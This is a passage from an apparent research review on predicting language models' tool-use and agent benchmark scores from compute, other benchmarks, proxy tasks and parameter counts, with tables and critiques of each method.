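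All three benchmarks test mathematics or expert knowledge, and none involves tools. The researchers suggest that for agents, a hint could replay part of a successful attempt and let the model finish it. Adapting the method to single tool calls looks simple, since a hint could give the function's name or the first few arguments. UltraTool and T-Eval already have the reference answers needed for such hints. A good test case would be LLaMA2-7B on UltraTool, where its near-zero scores led to an impossible forecast of 106 for the 70B model.

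### Predicting agent scores from ordinary benchmarks

Another approach uses models' existing scores on other tests instead of the loss. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) draws on scores for 77 open models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other abilities. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The paper applies principal component analysis, a method for finding a few weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models.

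One combination, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which mainly reflect reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%. A model's position on these three factors then serves as a summary of what it can do. Two formulas connect the factors to training compute and to the score on a new task:

$A = k × ln(C) + v$

$ln(s/(1 − s)) = w × A + d$

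- A is the model's ability. There are three such values, but the idea is the same with one.
- C is the compute used in training.
- k and v differ between families, because some developers get more ability from the same compute.
- s is the score on the new task, as a fraction of 1.
- w and d depend on the task but are the same for every family.

The researchers can therefore use all the families at once to learn how ability relates to performance on the new task. They don't need to know the models' sizes for that part, so they can include closed models whose developers don't publish them.

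They first tried the method on four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. For the two that don't involve arithmetic, they fitted the formulas to 47 models with no more training compute than LLaMA2-7B and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. For the arithmetic tasks, they used a lower compute cutoff. The predictions were accurate, and much better than those from compute alone. With this many models, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves. They published their formulas in advance and later tested them on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B, and the formulas predicted their scores well.

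The agent tests are closer to tool use. Ruan and colleagues used AgentBench and a similar benchmark, AgentBoard. LLaMA2's 13B and 70B chat models nearly tied on AgentBench. The researchers held back the top 10% of models (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard). The remaining models scored more than 10 points lower, but the formulas still predicted the held-back scores accurately. Programming scores had a large weight in both predictions, which makes sense for tasks that involve exact commands.

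That result is impressive, but it comes from only three predictions. The forecast also uses GPT-4's known scores on ordinary benchmarks. A model that doesn't exist yet has no such scores, so a developer has to estimate its ability from compute, using the smaller members of its family.

Substituting the first formula into the second implies that, within a family, the score on the logit scale should follow a straight line as the logarithm of compute increases. All the LLaMA2 models trained on the same amount of text, so their compute is roughly proportional to their size. On UltraTool in English, LLaMA2's score rises by 1.91 logit units per doubling of model size from 7B to 13B, but by only 0.28 per doubling from 13B to 70B, so no straight line fits both increases. A formula can therefore work well on average across many families and still forecast one of them poorly.

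In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested several predictors on 38 models by fitting curves to older models and predicting newer ones. The six benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, which weight large misses more heavily. Elo ratings are based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers.

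| Predictor | Error (points) |
|---|---|
| General ability from other benchmarks | 6.8 |
| Elo rating | 8.0 |
| Training compute | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

Scores on other benchmarks again predict tool-use scores better than compute does, but an error of 7 points is larger than many score gaps between neighbouring model sizes in Qwen families.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast agent scores for January 2026. They predicted that models would solve 54% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified with simple software around the model and 87% with the best available. Measured scores also depend on this software. One version of Claude solved about 33% of the problems with the simple software and 62% with the best public system. The agent forecasts use release dates instead of model size, so they don't predict how a larger model from the same release would score.

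### Choosing a training recipe with proxy tasks

*Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents the only method here designed for tool use. It helps developers who are training several versions of a model predict early which will use tools best. Models are nearly useless at tool calls before fine-tuning, so the method relies on other tasks they can already do, which the researchers call proxy tasks.

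1. They start with 42 benchmarks covering problem-solving, language, knowledge, comprehension and reasoning.
2. They compute an alignment score for each, which is how closely its ranking of 34 existing models matches the ranking on T-Eval. Programming, mathematics and exam questions come out near the top, and some language tests near the bottom.
3. They compute a consistency score. For this they train small models on different data, and others on the same kind of data in a different random order. A good proxy task shows large differences in the first group and small ones in the second.
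4. They weight each task by its alignment and consistency, and add up the weighted scores of a partly trained model.
5. They rank the models by this total, fine-tune each one on examples of function calls, and compare the ranking with the actual scores on T-Eval and on CIBench, a test of using a code interpreter.

The second and third steps conflict. Programming and mathematics tasks align best with tool use, but small models early in training do too badly on them for the scores to be informative. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked consistency on six easier tasks, mostly reading comprehension and inference in Chinese. The consistency scores are also rough, because one group had five models and the other had only three, each trained on less than a third as much text.

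The main experiment combines three ways of filtering the data with two learning-rate schedules, giving six training recipes. The researchers trained a 1.8B and a 7B model with each recipe. The six recipes form 15 pairs, and the table shows how many of these each method put in the wrong order. Random guessing would get 7.5 pairs wrong on average.

| Method | 1.8B, T-Eval | 1.8B, CIBench | 7B, T-Eval | 7B, CIBench |
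|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted proxy tasks | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain average of proxy tasks | 6 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Loss-based ranking (perplexity) | 6 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Scaling-law extrapolation | 10 | 8 | 10 | 11 |

The proxy method is clearly better than guessing, because a random order would have only a 1 in 120 chance of getting at most one T-Eval pair wrong. The scaling-law baseline seems to have given no useful information about which recipe was best. Its results look worse than guessing, but a random order would get 10 or more pairs wrong about 23% of the time.

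The recipes also produced models with very similar T-Eval scores, ranging from 21.9 to 23.9 at 1.8B and from 56.2 to 59.5 at 7B. Two of the 1.8B models are only 0.05 points apart, so ranking them correctly must be partly luck. The comparison is hard for an ordinary scaling law, which has little chance of separating models with the same size and amount of training.

The best results come from the end of training, at 3.6 trillion tokens, so they predict the effect of fine-tuning but save no training compute. After 2.4 trillion tokens, the method got 5 pairs wrong on T-Eval at 1.8B and 3 at 7B. Three of the errors at each size were unavoidable because the two learning-rate schedules hadn't yet diverged and the models had identical scores. Among the other 12 pairs, the method made two mistakes at 1.8B and none at 7B, and it did equally well after only 0.5 trillion tokens. This is promising for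 choosing data early, but the evidence covers only the ordering of three data filters at two sizes.

None of this forecasts how tool-use scores grow with model size, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it does. Using the method that way would be a mistake. In their results, the average proxy total rises from 47.2 at 1.8B to 51.7 at 7B, while the average T-Eval score rises from 22.7 to 58.2. A straight line fitted to the six 1.8B models would predict a T-Eval score of 27.5 for the average 7B model, about 31 points too low.

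### Nine models of known size

*Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of size as a predictor. Its benchmark, TAE-Bench, has 191 long tasks, such as checking expense claims against photographs of receipts. Every model gets the same 27 tools and the same software. Nine of the 27 models tested have comparable published sizes, and all nine are mixture-of-experts models.

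| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 309 | 55.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 | 66.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 428 | 58.6 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 428 | 55.5 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,020 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2,400 | 71.2 |
| Qwen4-Max | 2,400 | 78.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 2,800 | 68.6 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2,800 | 84.8 |

Liu, Tan and colleagues fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of total parameters. The line explains 68% of the variance in accuracy, but they calculated that figure on the same nine models they used to fit the line, so it doesn't show how well the line would predict a new model's score. With so few points, one unusual model can also pull the line noticeably towards itself.

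The researchers therefore left out each model in turn, fitted the line to the other eight and predicted the missing model's score. The share of variance explained fell to 43%. The typical error of these predictions is about 7 points, compared with 9.5 points when the nine-model average is used for every model. Size helps predict scores, but a developer who relied on it would still often rank two models in the wrong order.

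The two Kimi models show the limit of any such formula. They have the same total and active parameter counts, so the line predicts about 77% for both, but one scored 8 points lower and the other 8 points higher. Whatever their developer, Moonshot, changed between the two releases mattered more than the difference in size between MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Kimi-K3, the larger of which has almost three times as many parameters but scored slightly lower.

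Mixing developers also makes the slope hard to interpret. The line rises by about 6 points per doubling of size, but the MiMo models from Xiaomi, the only developer with two sizes in the table, gain about 9. One pair can't establish the effect within families, particularly since the Pro and Flash versions may also differ in training. The table has no model below 309 billion parameters, so the results can't be extended to the sizes of LLaMA2.

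TAE-Bench doesn't show whether total or active parameters predict better, either. In all nine models, between 3% and 6% of the parameters are active, so the two counts rise almost together. For example, larger models tended to need fewer tool calls for the same tasks, and the number of calls had a correlation of −0.72 with total parameters and −0.71 with active ones. Separating the two would require models with similar total counts but very different active counts.

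*Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) compares models of three sizes that were given the same kind of extra training for agents, then tested on difficult research questions that require web searches. Average accuracy was 20.4% at 1B parameters, 32.7% at 4B and 48.9% at 30B. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters. A straight line through the two smaller models' scores, plotted against the logarithm of total parameters, forecasts 51% for the largest model, which is 2 points too high. Using its active parameters instead gives a forecast of 30%.

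The close match assumes that the "1B" model has 1 billion parameters. If it had 1.7 billion, like one of the Qwen3 models, the forecast from total parameters would be 62%. Size predicts scores even less well across models from different developers. The 30B model outscored DeepSeek-V3.1 (43.0%) and Kimi-K2 (29.6%), although both are many times larger.
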